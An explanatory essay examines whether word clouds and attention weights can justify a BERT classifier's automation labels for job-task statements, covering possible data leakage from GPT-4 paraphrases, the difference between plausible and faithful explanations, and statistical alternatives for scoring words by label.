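# How far word clouds and attention weights can justify a text classifier's labels for job tasks

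## A classifier of job tasks and the word clouds offered in its support

A text classifier is a program that gives a piece of writing one label from a fixed list, as a spam filter does with email. Researchers who study the future of work now use classifiers to label task statements, short sentences that each describe one thing a worker does, such as "Calibrate sensors to ensure accurate readings". O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, holds nearly 20,000 of these. Most panels of experts couldn't comfortably rate that many, so experts label a sample and a program learns from the sample to label the rest.

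The labels concern automation. Economists have long distinguished routine work from work that depends on people. Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, describe routine occupations as consisting mainly of tasks with well-defined procedures, which algorithms can easily perform. Non-routine tasks call for judgement, persuasion, care or dexterity. When a classifier that has learned this distinction labels a sentence describing a task, it makes a forecast about somebody's job. People who plan training or policy may act on the forecast, so they have good reason to ask why a task got its label.

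The classifier outputs a label and a probability but no reasons. To fill this gap, some researchers present a word cloud, in which the size of each word represents a number, usually how often the word occurs. Attention weights are numbers between 0 and 1 inside the model, and many authors treat them as a measure of how much each word contributed to the label. If the largest words in the cloud look sensible, researchers take that as support for the labels. How much support the cloud gives depends on what it measures and which claim it is meant to support.

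Xu, Yang and colleagues took this approach in *From Occupations to Tasks* (2025), which serves as the running example. They had presented the work at a computing conference in 2023. Xu then reprinted most of it, with a few changes that matter below, as a chapter of a doctoral thesis, *Granular AI Risk Modelling from Tasks to Occupations And Workforce Implications* (2025).

### The statements and the votes

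Xu and colleagues randomly sampled 13,199 items from three public sources: 5,060 task statements from O*NET, 4,783 entries from ESCO (the European Commission's classification of skills and occupations) and 3,356 statements from the Australian government's Labour Market Insights. Five experts voted on a label for each item. "Substitution" meant that the task was fully automatable, "Complementarity" that automation could do part of it with a human still involved, and "Negligibility" that automation was unlikely.

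The voting process drew on existing theory. Under one hypothesis, technology favours high-skill work and replaces low-skill routine jobs; under another, it replaces routine tasks at any skill level. The paper adds six "bottlenecks" where people still outperform machines: complex problem solving, social interaction and emotional intelligence, fine motor skills, creative ability, understanding of context, and ethical decisions. It also uses this list to interpret its word clouds.

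The stated voting rule is hard to reconcile with the published class counts. A class became the final label if it received more than three of the five votes, so at least four experts had to agree. Yet the counts add up to 13,199, the full number of sampled statements, so every statement received a label. Such agreement on every one of more than thirteen thousand forecasts is very unlikely. Perhaps "more than three" was meant to be "three or more", but a split of two, two and one would still produce no label. Xu and colleagues do not explain how they settled such cases, and they give no measure of agreement among the experts.

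Xu's thesis reports expert agreement for a later project, in which three annotators matched 300 pairs of job tasks and AI capabilities. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was between 0.88 and 0.90. These values do not show how closely the five people forecasting the automation of 13,199 tasks agreed.

The workload was also unusually heavy. If all five experts in the running case voted on every task, each cast 13,199 votes. By comparison, Duckworth, Graham and Osborne (2019) surveyed more than 150 experts in machine learning, robotics and AI on how automatable specific tasks were at the time, and collected over 4,500 ratings, about thirty per person. The five experts' labels served as the classifier's ground truth, and checking whether they are right requires outside measures of automation.

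### How BERT gets from a sentence to a label

The classifier is BERT, a language model that Google researchers released in 2018. It is far smaller than the chatbots of 2026, but models in its family are still commonly used to sort text. Xu and colleagues chose it because a word's meaning depends on the words around it. They give the example of "run", which means different things in "run a program" and "run a marathon".

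BERT first cuts a sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adds two special ones: a classification token (CLS) at the start and a separator (SEP) at the end. Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers. The model then revises these vectors again and again, and at each revision every token's vector takes in something from the others. The rule for this mixing is the attention formula:

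$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The model computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector for every token and stores them in the matrices Q, K and V. It multiplies Q by the transposed K, which compares every query with every key and gives a score for each pair of tokens. It then divides the scores by the square root of $d_k$, the number of entries in a key vector, to keep them in a workable range. The softmax function turns each row of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, called the attention weights. The model multiplies the values by these weights and adds up the results.

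Suppose the query for the token "load" produces scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0 against the keys for "load", "trucks" and "daily". Softmax raises e to each score, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and divides each result by their sum to get weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The new vector for "load" adds together 67 percent of its own value, 24 percent of the value for "trucks" and 9 percent of the value for "daily".

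BERT does this many times for each sentence. Each layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel with their own queries, keys, values and weights, and the layers are stacked. The standard smaller version has twelve layers of twelve heads, so it produces 144 tables of weights for a single sentence. After the last layer, a final step normally uses the state of the classification token to compute one number for each of the three labels, and a second softmax turns these numbers into probabilities. Training gradually adjusts all the model's parameters to raise the probability of the experts' label.

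According to Xu and colleagues, words that matter more to the meaning of a sentence receive higher attention scores, and the weights reveal "which parts of the input sentence are most influential in determining the output". The attention formula does not establish this, because it only determines how much of one token's value goes into another token's vector, in one head of one layer. By the upper layers, the vector at "trucks" already contains information from the rest of the sentence, so a large weight there is no longer simply a weight on the word "trucks". The claim that a larger weight means more influence on the label is a hypothesis about the trained model. It may hold well, badly or only in some heads, so it needs testing.

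### How accurate the classifier was

The paper splits its data 8:1:1 into training, evaluation and test sets. It scores each model by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of the statements given a label that truly carry it, and recall is the share of the statements truly carrying a label that the model finds. The scores are computed for each class and then averaged. The table below gives the paper's F1 scores, with the thesis figure in parentheses wherever Xu changed it.

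| Model | O*NET | ESCO | Australian data | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.609 | 0.591 | 0.657 | 0.591 |
| Support vector machine | 0.605 | 0.571 | 0.645 | 0.581 |
| Random forest | 0.592 | 0.565 | 0.640 | 0.589 |
| BiLSTM (recurrent) | 0.753 | 0.788 (0.745) | 0.900 (0.814) | 0.767 |
| GRU (recurrent) | 0.771 (0.751) | 0.761 | 0.866 (0.814) | 0.761 |
| Convolutional network | 0.778 (0.744) | 0.782 (0.752) | 0.847 (0.801) | 0.772 |
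| ALBERT | 0.699 | 0.770 (0.761) | 0.795 | 0.680 |
| ELECTRA | 0.760 | 0.729 | 0.812 | 0.743 |
| BERT | 0.759 | 0.770 | 0.820 | 0.794 |

BERT scores highest on the combined data, at 0.794, while logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method, reaches 0.591. The twenty-point gap is large and suggests that the labels depend on more than the simplest models could extract from the text. But BERT loses its lead over the other neural networks when each of the three sources is taken alone. It ranks fourth on every source, behind at least one recurrent network (a model that works through a sentence word by word) on two of them and behind both on the third, and the order of the models changes with the source. On the Australian data, the BiLSTM beats BERT by eight points.

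The table in Xu's thesis differs from the paper's only in the figures for BERT's competitors, and every change in F1 is downward. Xu does not explain the changes. With the new figures, BERT ranks first on ESCO and the Australian data and a close second on O*NET. The text around the table still gives the old results, in which the GRU leads on O*NET and the BiLSTM leads on the Australian data at about 0.90. A new paragraph in the thesis calls BERT's advantage "modest but consistent", which fits the revised table but not the original.

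Both the paper and the thesis contain some numbers that cannot be right. The F1 of a class cannot exceed the average of its precision and recall, and the same holds after averaging over classes. But in the paper, the convolutional network has a precision of 0.7695, a recall of 0.7742 and an F1 of 0.7778 on O*NET. That anomaly is gone from the thesis, but there is another in the BiLSTM's Australian results. Xu and colleagues also name DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, among their competitors, but report no results for it. These slips are small and none is in BERT's own row, but they are a reason not to rely on differences of a point or two.

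Chance is another reason. A test set of about 1,320 statements, a tenth of the 13,199, has a sampling error of roughly two points either way, and BERT's lead over the convolutional network on the combined data is 2.2 points. The random starting point of training adds more noise. Boulila, Varone and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage-Aware Calibrated Decision-Level Fusion for Mental-Health Text Classification*, trained one model of the BERT family three times on the same Reddit posts and got F1 scores from 0.799 to 0.835, although one of their four classes had only 75 test posts, which makes such swings larger.

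### Paraphrases on both sides of the split

The way Xu and colleagues enlarged their data raises a more serious doubt about the 0.794. Of the 13,199 statements, 6,567 were labelled Complementarity, 4,027 Substitution and 2,605 Negligibility. A model trained on such uneven classes tends to predict the smallest too rarely, so they had GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, paraphrase statements to even out the numbers. They used automated checks and expert review to confirm that the paraphrases kept the original meaning. In their published example, a statement about generating reports with charts and graphs becomes one about creating reports with diagrams and plots.

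After this step, each of the three classes holds about 8,000 statements, for a total of 24,143, and nearly 11,000 of these are paraphrases. These figures assume that the "augmented" rows of the paper's data table give the full size of each class, which seems safe because the Australian Complementarity count is 1,776 both before and after augmentation.

The paper does not report whether the data were split before or after paraphrasing, or whether all versions of a sentence were kept together. If the paraphrasing came first and the split was random, a test statement with one sibling (another version of the same sentence) would have an 80 percent chance of having that sibling in the training set. With two siblings, the chance that at least one is there rises to 1 − 0.2², or 96 percent. Two siblings would be typical in the Negligibility class, which grew about threefold. The model would have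 trained on a correctly labelled paraphrase of most of these test statements, so its score would partly measure memory instead of performance on new sentences, which the test is meant to estimate.

Machine-learning researchers call this data leakage, and the remedy is well known. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021), a guide for academic researchers, advises against augmenting data before splitting it, because the test samples may then be mostly variants of the training samples. A paper can show that it avoided this problem in a few sentences. *The Erosion of LLM Signatures* (2025), a study of machine-paraphrased scientific ideas, does so by stating that all paraphrases from one research problem stayed on the same side of the split.

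Removing near-duplicates afterwards is not enough. Boulila and colleagues examined 262,276 Reddit records on mental health, of which 113,081 were altered copies of original posts. In a random 80/10/10 split, 50.2 percent of the test records had a related record in the training set. A standard search for overlapping wording flagged 29.1 percent of the test records, but 30 percent of the unflagged ones still had a related record in training. Such a search misses good paraphrases because they share few words with their source. Their solution was to split the original posts first, assign each copy to the same set as its original, and then discard the copies in the validation and test sets.

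How much leakage inflates a score varies enormously:

- Hammad and Rababah (2026), in *Domain-informed density extraction for robust mental health classification*, studied posts that researchers had cut into chunks and duplicated before the split. By the account of Boulila and colleagues, F1 fell from about 0.96 to 0.67 once they split by original post.
- *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026) reports a milder case, with purchase records. DistilBERT scored 87.1 percent when identical items could fall on both sides and 83.0 percent when they could not. Within the leaky split, it scored 92.5 percent on items it had seen and 78.5 percent on new ones.
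- In *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features* (2026), the shared element was the author of the posts, and separating authors cost only about 0.7 points.

None of these studies used GPT-4 paraphrases of short sentences, so their results can't be used to correct the figure for the job-task classifier. The true figure might be close to 0.794 or well below it.

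One result in the paper may be a sign of leakage. When Xu and colleagues varied the amount of paraphrasing, precision on O*NET and ESCO rose modestly up to twice the original data, levelled off, and then jumped at four times. They took the jump as a sign of possible overfitting and stayed at or below double. But an overfitted model does well on its training data and worse on new data, while leakage would raise test scores as paraphrases multiply. They do not state which statements they measured precision on, so the jump is only a hint of leakage.

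Leakage could also explain part of the twenty-point gap between BERT and logistic regression. BERT is good at recognising similar meaning in different words, so it would benefit from having a paraphrase of a test task in the training set. Logistic regression in this kind of work usually relies on word counts and would benefit less.

Because some labels have a larger share of paraphrased statements than others, GPT-4's writing style can also help predict the label. By the published counts, GPT-4 wrote about two thirds of the Negligibility statements, half of the Substitution statements, and fewer than a fifth of the Complementarity statements. In the Australian data, no Complementarity statement is a paraphrase. A classifier could therefore learn to predict labels from GPT-4's style (the published example replaces "examining" with "scrutinizing"), which is not a sound reason for assigning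 them. If the test set also contains paraphrases, this shortcut will work there too, and the problem will not show up in the accuracy figure.

The paper does not state whether its accuracy table reports results for the original statements or the augmented ones. If the test set contained only original statements and the training set contained none of their paraphrases, the leakage objection does not apply.

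### What the clouds contain

Xu and colleagues present one word cloud for each label under the heading of attention weights. For Substitution, they list "using system", "machinery operate", "data record", "routine perform" and "trucks load" as prominent terms, and comment that such tasks are routine and predictable and so more prone to automation. For the other two labels, they give one combined list of terms that they say hint at human judgement or interaction: "information provide", "educational program", "research conduct", "medical procedures", "human expertise" and "children care". They conclude that the tasks correlate with recognised bottlenecks to automation, "corroborating the model's predictions".

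Pooling Complementarity and Negligibility in one list obscures the difference between two forecasts, the first of which covers half of the original statements. The combined list can't explain why the model predicts that one teaching task will be partly automated and another left alone.

It is also unclear what a word's size represents. The paper does not specify which layer or head the attention weights came from, or how weights from many sentences were combined into one number per term. Attention weights belong to single tokens, but the clouds show pairs of words, often with the verb after its object, so some further processing must have produced the pairs. The paper also does not identify the texts behind the clouds. They could be the training statements, the test statements or the 19,530 O*NET statements labelled afterwards, with or without paraphrases, sorted by the experts' labels or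 by the model's. The sizes may even reflect how often words occur, as in an ordinary word cloud, and depend little on attention.

The word clouds are also in tension with the paper's reason for using BERT, which is that a word's meaning depends on its context. The paper suggests that "Write a report" might be automatable and "Write a creative story" might not. A word cloud removes that context, so "Information provide" could come from a sentence about printing timetables or from one about counselling a patient.

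### Three things that "justify" could mean

A word cloud offered in support of a classifier's labels could be meant to support any of three claims. The first is that certain words are associated with certain labels, for example that statements containing "routine" tend to be labelled Substitution. The second is that the model relied on those words and would have assigned different labels without them. The third is that the labels are correct, meaning that the tasks are as open to automation as their labels indicate.

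A word can be associated with a label without the model relying on it, and a model that does rely on it can still assign the wrong label. If statements containing "routine" also tend to begin with a particular verb, the model may rely on the verb and not use "routine" at all. Suppose another statement describes entering children's attendance into a database. A model that assigned Negligibility because of the word "children" would be relying on the kind of word the cloud displays, but its label would be doubtful, since entering data is a textbook routine task. A model can also assign the right label for a bad reason, for instance by detecting GPT-4's style.

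Researchers have two established terms for assessing the claim about reliance, plausibility and faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible regardless of whether the model was correct or the explanation is faithful. Faithfulness is also separate from correctness. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by Camburu that distinguishes a faithful explanation from a sound argument for the right answer. A faithful explanation may look silly because it accurately describes a silly rule the model used.

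Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to check an explanation would not need one. People can judge only whether an explanation matches their own idea of how the task should be done, which is plausibility. Nor does an explanation's usefulness show that it is faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Its users would soon make better decisions, because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model worked.

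Xu and colleagues compare the terms in the word clouds with a human list of what makes work hard to automate, find a match, and treat it as evidence for the model. Critics object to this form of inference. The match shows that the clouds are plausible, but it would look much the same if the model relied on other features of the same sentences, because the sentences labelled Substitution would still often mention machinery and trucks.

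The match is even weaker evidence that the labels are correct, because the reasoning is circular. The experts based their votes partly on the bottlenecks, and the model learned to reproduce those votes. When words for care, teaching and expertise cluster under the less automatable labels, this shows that the training worked. It cannot show that the bottlenecks are real, and neither can the F1 of 0.794, which measures agreement with the votes. The standard for a correct label is also less obvious than it seems, since Xu specifies in the thesis that the labels concern the potential for automation rather than the adoption of particular systems. A task could therefore deserve the label Substitution and still employ people for decades.

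None of this makes the clouds unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg also criticise declaring a method unfaithful because of one counterexample. Any readable explanation simplifies the model and will fail somewhere, so they want to know how faithful it is, for which models and on which inputs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, since researchers have to use indirect tests that rest on different assumptions, and the results can vary with the task and the model.

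### Why authors use the pictures anyway

Attention weights and word clouds are appealing partly because they are easy to produce. The model computes attention weights whenever it labels a sentence, and a word cloud takes only a few lines of code. Word clouds also require no statistical training to read, which helps when the intended audience includes workers and policymakers. In the running case, the clouds take up one paragraph of a short paper whose main argument is about accuracy. The paper's headline result, that 244 of 974 O*NET occupations consist mostly of Substitution tasks, does not depend on them.

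Word clouds can also catch gross errors. If the largest terms under Negligibility had been fragments of Australian government boilerplate, or stock phrases from GPT-4's paraphrases, that would have been good reason to recheck the data before labelling 19,530 statements. Clouds are much weaker evidence that a classifier is sound, because a model with a hidden shortcut can also produce a good one, especially when the shortcut lies in something a cloud of content words does not show, such as sentence length or word order.

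## What word frequencies in task statements can show

The word clouds of Xu and colleagues may be plain frequency clouds, in which a word's size reflects how often it occurs under a given label. Such a cloud can support the claim that certain words go with certain labels, but how well it does so depends on choices that readers often can't see. *Word Clouds in the Wild* (Hicke, Goenka and Alexander, 2022) examined more than 500 clouds from journalism and the digital humanities. Just over a third of the documents included at least one cloud without explaining how it was made.

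### From statements to sized words

Of two invented task statements, "Cook with children" could come from a teacher's job and "Cook for children" from a job in a school kitchen. A program that draws a frequency cloud first tokenises the text, here by splitting it into words, and pools the words from all statements with the same label. This loses the order of the words and the boundaries between statements.

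The program then drops stop words, which are very common words such as "the", "of", "with" and "for". Both statements are now reduced to "cook" and "children", so the program can't distinguish teaching from catering. Next it counts each remaining word. The total doesn't show whether 300 occurrences come from 300 different tasks or from one stock phrase that an agency repeats. Finally, the program draws the most frequent words, sized by their counts, and leaves out the rest. A cloud for one label doesn't show the counts themselves or how common its words are under the other labels.

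### Common words and characteristic words

The most important limitation of a word cloud for one class is that it doesn't show how often the same words occur in other classes. Suppose a human-centred class and a routine class contain 20,000 words each. "Provide" occurs 300 times in the human-centred class and 200 times in the routine class, while "load" occurs 4 times in the human-centred class and 40 times in the routine class. In a cloud of the routine class, "provide" has five times the count of "load", although "provide" is more typical of the human-centred class.

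Term frequency divides a word's count $y_{w,i}$ in class $i$ by the total number of words $n_i$ in that class:

$$\text{TF}_{w,i}=\frac{y_{w,i}}{n_i}$$

This corrects for classes of different length but doesn't change the ranking within a class. Subtracting one class's frequency from the other's still ranks "provide" above "load", because the difference is 0.5 percentage points for "provide" and 0.18 for "load".

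Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin' Words*, had the same problem when they compared how Democrats and Republicans in the US Senate spoke about abortion in 1999 and 2000. Raw counts made "the", "of" and "and" look like Republican words only because Republicans had spoken more. Using proportions removed that bias, but common words still filled both parties' lists. The usual remedy is a stop list, which they think misdiagnoses the problem. Common words dominate because chance alone produces large differences in the proportions of frequent words. A stop list also deletes "her", which matters in a debate about abortion, and moves "Senate" up the list just because it is common.

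Another popular remedy is TF-IDF, short for term frequency times inverse document frequency. It multiplies term frequency by a factor that shrinks as more documents contain the word:

$$\text{TF-IDF}_{w,i}=\frac{y_{w,i}}{n_i}\,\ln\frac{N}{N_w}$$

Here $N$ is the number of documents and $N_w$ the number that contain the word. If each class counts as one document, the method fails because "provide" and "load" both occur in both classes, so the logarithm is ln 1 and both words score zero. If each statement counts as a document, the factor measures how rare a word is among all tasks, not how unevenly it is distributed across the labels. With 2,500 statements of 16 words each, and no word repeated within a statement, "provide" scores about 0.016 in the routine class and "load" about 0.008.

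The log-odds ratio compares the classes directly. A word's odds in a class are its count divided by the count of all other words there, and the measure is the difference between the logarithms of the two odds:

$$\delta_w=\ln\frac{y_{w,1}}{n_1-y_{w,1}}-\ln\frac{y_{w,2}}{n_2-y_{w,2}}$$

"Provide" leans towards the human-centred class by 0.41, while "load" leans towards the routine class by 2.30, so its odds are ten times as high there. Contrast therefore ranks "load" higher, as intuition suggests it should, but it exaggerates the importance of rare words. In the Senate speeches, the odds of a Republican using a form of "baby" were 5.4 times those of a Democrat, but for "April" they were 7.4 times. If only one side uses a word, the ratio is infinite unless the analyst adds a small number such as 0.5 to each count.

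Monroe and colleagues fix this in two steps. They divide the log-odds ratio by its estimated standard error, which gives a z-score and holds back words with little evidence behind them. They also add an informative Dirichlet prior, a statistical way of building in what is already known about how common each word is. In effect, each class receives $\alpha_0$ extra words of ordinary text, of which $\alpha_w$ are the word in question:

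$$\delta_w=\ln\frac{y_{w,1}+\alpha_w}{n_1+\alpha_0-y_{w,1}-\alpha_w}-\ln\frac{y_{w,2}+\alpha_w}{n_2+\alpha_0-y_{w,2}-\alpha_w}$$

$$z_w\approx\frac{\delta_w}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{y_{w,1}+\alpha_w}+\dfrac{1}{y_{w,2}+\alpha_w}}}$$

The table applies this to the invented counts and to a rare word, "tarpaulin". The prior adds 10,000 words of background text to each class. That text contains "provide" 100 times, "load" 10 times and "tarpaulin" once. All scores are absolute values.

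| | "provide" | "load" | "tarpaulin" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count, human-centred class | 300 | 4 | 0 |
| Count, routine class | 200 | 40 | 3 |
| Log-odds ratio | 0.41 | 2.30 | 1.95 (after adding 0.5) |
| z-score | 4.50 | 4.39 | 1.29 |
| Log-odds ratio with prior | 0.29 | 1.27 | 1.39 |
| z-score with prior | 3.81 | 4.21 | 1.24 |

The z-score corrects the ranking of "tarpaulin", but it also puts "provide" back level with "load", because a small relative difference in the frequency of a very common word can be as well established as a large one in a less common word. Adding the prior puts "load" slightly ahead. No single formula gives the true size of a word, so a cloud is hard to interpret, even as a description of the text, unless its formula is stated.

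An ordinary word cloud also fills the page whether or not the classes differ. Monroe and colleagues tried a stricter prior that sets doubtful differences to zero. When they applied it to Senate speeches congratulating home-state sports teams, where they expected no party difference, only a handful of words kept nonzero scores, all very small.

### A cloud with no model behind it

Sorting the task statements by the experts' votes and counting the words in each group produces a word cloud for each label without a classifier. If these clouds look like the published ones, the published clouds are not evidence of how BERT reached its labels.

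Word counts can show a similar pattern when the statements are sorted by the model's predictions instead. Suppose a model swaps the two labels on a random fifth of the statements in the invented example. "Load" would then occur about 33 times under the predicted routine label and 11 times under the other. The contrast is weaker, but the word still looks routine.

A word can be large in the cloud even if it was never in the model's input. Suppose we delete "load" from every statement before the model classifies it, then restore the word before drawing the cloud. If the model can still recognise most of these tasks from "trucks" and "pallets", "load" will be almost as large as before.

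As a control, researchers could draw three word clouds with the same formula, one each for the experts' labels, the model's predictions and the model's errors. In the first two, only the differences would be evidence about the model. The errors are likely to be the most informative. For example, researchers could take the statements that experts labelled Complementarity and compare those the model wrongly labelled Substitution with those it labelled correctly. If "record" is much more common in the wrongly labelled statements, the model may be treating it as a sign of Substitution regardless of who is recording or what is being recorded.

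If the model mislabels one in five of the 1,320 test statements, there are only about 260 errors, spread over six kinds of confusion, so many of the differences in word frequency would be noise. Training the model ten times, each time holding out a different tenth of the original statements together with their paraphrases, would give roughly ten times as many errors. Even then, a word that is common among the errors may not have caused them, and showing that it did requires changing the text.

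### What a count does with context

A frequency cloud counts "run" in "run a program" and "run a marathon" as the same word. A contrast cloud may omit "run", because a word that is equally common under both labels has a log-odds ratio of zero, no matter how much the model uses it in combination with neighbouring words.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, gives an extreme case of this, using a toy grammar for reviews such as "the pizza was delicious". In one version, half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones contain a negated verb. A positive review then either praises the food or denies that it was bad, and a negative one does the reverse. Neither "wasn't" nor "delicious" correlates with the verdict, yet changing either one flips it. A word cloud that selects words by how much their frequency differs between positive and negative reviews would therefore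 leave out both.

A model that only counts words could separate the tasks in the running case, where "program" and "marathon" differ, and in the paper's other example, where "report" and "story" differ. These phrases are therefore a weaker argument for context than they seem. "Train staff to use machines" and "Use machines to train staff" describe different work with the same five words, so any method based on single words must treat them as identical. Word pairs, which the published clouds contain, would recover a little of the lost word order.

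If BERT outperforms logistic regression in Xu and colleagues' study because it uses context, single words can't explain its labels, and a word cloud omits what made the model better. A simple word-counting model should have done nearly as well if single words were enough to assign the labels. Part of BERT's lead may also be due to leakage.

### When word weights are the decision rule

For one kind of model, a list of scored words does describe how it decides. A linear bag-of-words model ignores word order and adds up a fixed weight for every word. With two labels, it computes

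$$s=b+\sum_w \beta_w x_w$$

where $x_w$ is the number of times word $w$ occurs in the statement, $\beta_w$ is the weight the model has learned for it, and $b$ is a constant. Suppose $b$ is 0.1, "load" has a weight of 1.2 and "trucks" has 0.8. "Load trucks" then scores 2.1, which logistic regression converts into a probability of 0.89 for the routine label. Without "trucks", the score is 1.3 and the probability 0.79. A cloud of these weights would be a picture of the rule itself, which a cloud of counts is not.

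A word's weight alone still doesn't show how much the word affects the labels overall. *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models*, a guide from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, predicts the wages of 534 American workers from a 1985 survey. Union membership gets the largest raw coefficient, but only because it runs from 0 to 1 while age runs over decades. Once the guide multiplies each coefficient by the spread of its feature, age, experience and education matter most. Similarly, a large weight on a word that occurs in two statements hardly affects the labels overall, and using TF-IDF values instead of counts changes the scale of every weight.

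A subtler problem is that a model can't separate the effects of correlated features well. In the wage data, age and experience rise together, and age gets a negative coefficient although older workers earn more on average. When the guide refits the model on different parts of the data, the two coefficients swap signs. Leaving out age makes the experience coefficient much steadier. If "load" and "trucks" always occurred together, weights of 1.2 and 0.8 would give exactly the same predictions as 2.0 and 0, but the word clouds would look quite different.

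A feature can even have a large weight without being associated with the label. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model uses age to correct the reading. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) shows the effect algebraically. If $x_1=s+d$ and $x_2=d$, the model recovers the signal $s$ as $x_1-x_2$, so the two weights are equal in magnitude even though $x_2$ contains only noise.

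*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) concludes that such cases refute the common belief that linear models are easy to interpret. That seems too strong if the question is what the model relied on, because the model does use the suppressor. But the conclusion is right for anyone who reads the weights as a list of words associated with a label. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) describes a remedy by Haufe and colleagues, who replace each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output. This removes the suppressor, but the result measures association with the output, much as a contrast cloud sorted by predictions does.

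### Strong associations that are shortcuts

A word can reliably predict a label for reasons unrelated to the task. The best-known evidence comes from natural language inference, where a program reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. To build the Stanford dataset SNLI, crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. The label depends on how the two sentences relate, so it should be hard to predict from the hypothesis alone.

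It gave away a great deal. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the words and word pairs of the hypotheses alone, and it got 67 percent right, against 34 percent for always guessing the commonest label. To find the clues, they ranked words by pointwise mutual information, which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

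$$\text{PMI}(w,l)=\log\frac{p(w,l)}{p(w)\,p(l)}$$

"Nobody", "no" and "never" signalled contradiction, since negating the premise is a quick way to contradict it. So did "cat", probably because many of the photographs behind the premises showed dogs. Gururangan and colleagues call such patterns annotation artefacts. They tested three models that used both sentences. The best scored 93.4 percent on the examples the hypothesis-only classifier had got right and 72.7 percent on the rest.

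Some of the clues would never appear in a cloud. Hypotheses that followed from the premise tended to be short, and a cloud does not show sentence length. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, point out that a ranking by PMI also misses very common words with a slight tilt. They use a z-score instead:

$$z=\frac{\hat{p}-p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the share of a word's $n$ occurrences that carry a given label, and $p_0$ is the share expected if the word were uninformative. On SNLI, "for" and "to" had the two highest scores for the neutral label. A typical stop list removes both words from the cloud.

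Gardner and colleagues then gave trained models single words as input. On SNLI, the 50 words with the highest z-scores for a label raised that label's predicted probability by 8 to 15 percentage points more than the 50 with the lowest. They concede that one-word inputs are unnatural, so the result may not hold for words in full sentences. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports a similar pattern, in which a logistic regression on word features could predict with over 78 percent accuracy which hypotheses would make a hypothesis-only model confident.

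The mechanism doesn't carry over directly to job tasks. O*NET's statements were written without an automation label in mind, whereas the crowd workers wrote each sentence to fit a label. Boilerplate from one of the three sources is also an unlikely shortcut, because the experts gave the Substitution label to 30 to 32 percent of the original statements from each source.

GPT-4's paraphrases are a likelier source of artefacts. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) had GPT-4 write hypotheses from the instructions given to SNLI's crowd workers. A BERT-based classifier given only the hypotheses labelled 96 percent of them correctly, compared with 72 percent of the human-written ones. The phrase "swimming in a pool" appeared in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions. In the running case, GPT-4 reworded existing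 sentences, but the uneven use of paraphrases could still tie words it uses often to particular labels.

The published counts show how strongly a word could be tied to a label. Suppose GPT-4 uses a word equally often in all its paraphrases, whatever their label, and the original task statements never contain it. About half of the word's occurrences would be in statements labeled Negligibility, 38 percent in those labeled Substitution and 13 percent in those labeled Complementarity, although each label makes up about a third of the enlarged dataset. By the formula of Gardner and colleagues, the word would have a z-score for Negligibility of 3.4 after 100 occurrences and 6.9 after 400. Comparing word frequencies in the originals and the paraphrases would find such words in minutes.

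### Using counts to find suspects

A strong association between a word and a label is not always a fault. Gardner and colleagues argue that no single word should predict the label in a true test of language understanding, but they accept that using such correlations is sensible when the goal is only accurate classification. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of words. Some are irrelevant, such as a director's name in a film review, and a model should ignore them. Others, such as "not", are necessary but not sufficient, so a model must use them together with the rest of the sentence.

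Only some word choices in a task statement should affect its label. Replacing "examine" with "scrutinize" should never change it. Replacing "patients" with "boxes" in "Lift patients into bed" might well change the label, but "patients" alone shouldn't determine it, because "Print labels for patients' files" is routine work. Words that should affect the label and words that shouldn't can look the same in a word cloud. As Eisenstein argues, telling them apart takes knowledge of the subject, which word counts don't supply.

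Word counts help narrow the search for phrases that a classifier may be relying on. *CKBP v2* (2023), which presents a dataset of commonsense statements, used the same z-score to check all 3,852 words in the dataset's vocabulary. It flagged 83, none of them frequent enough to cause much concern. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (2023), a PMI table showed that phrases such as "a cause for" were strongly associated with one answer. The researchers then paraphrased the questions and renamed the variables to test whether the models' success depended on such phrases. Similar lists could expose an answer accidentally left in the input text, or a stock phrase that one agency attaches to every task of a certain kind.

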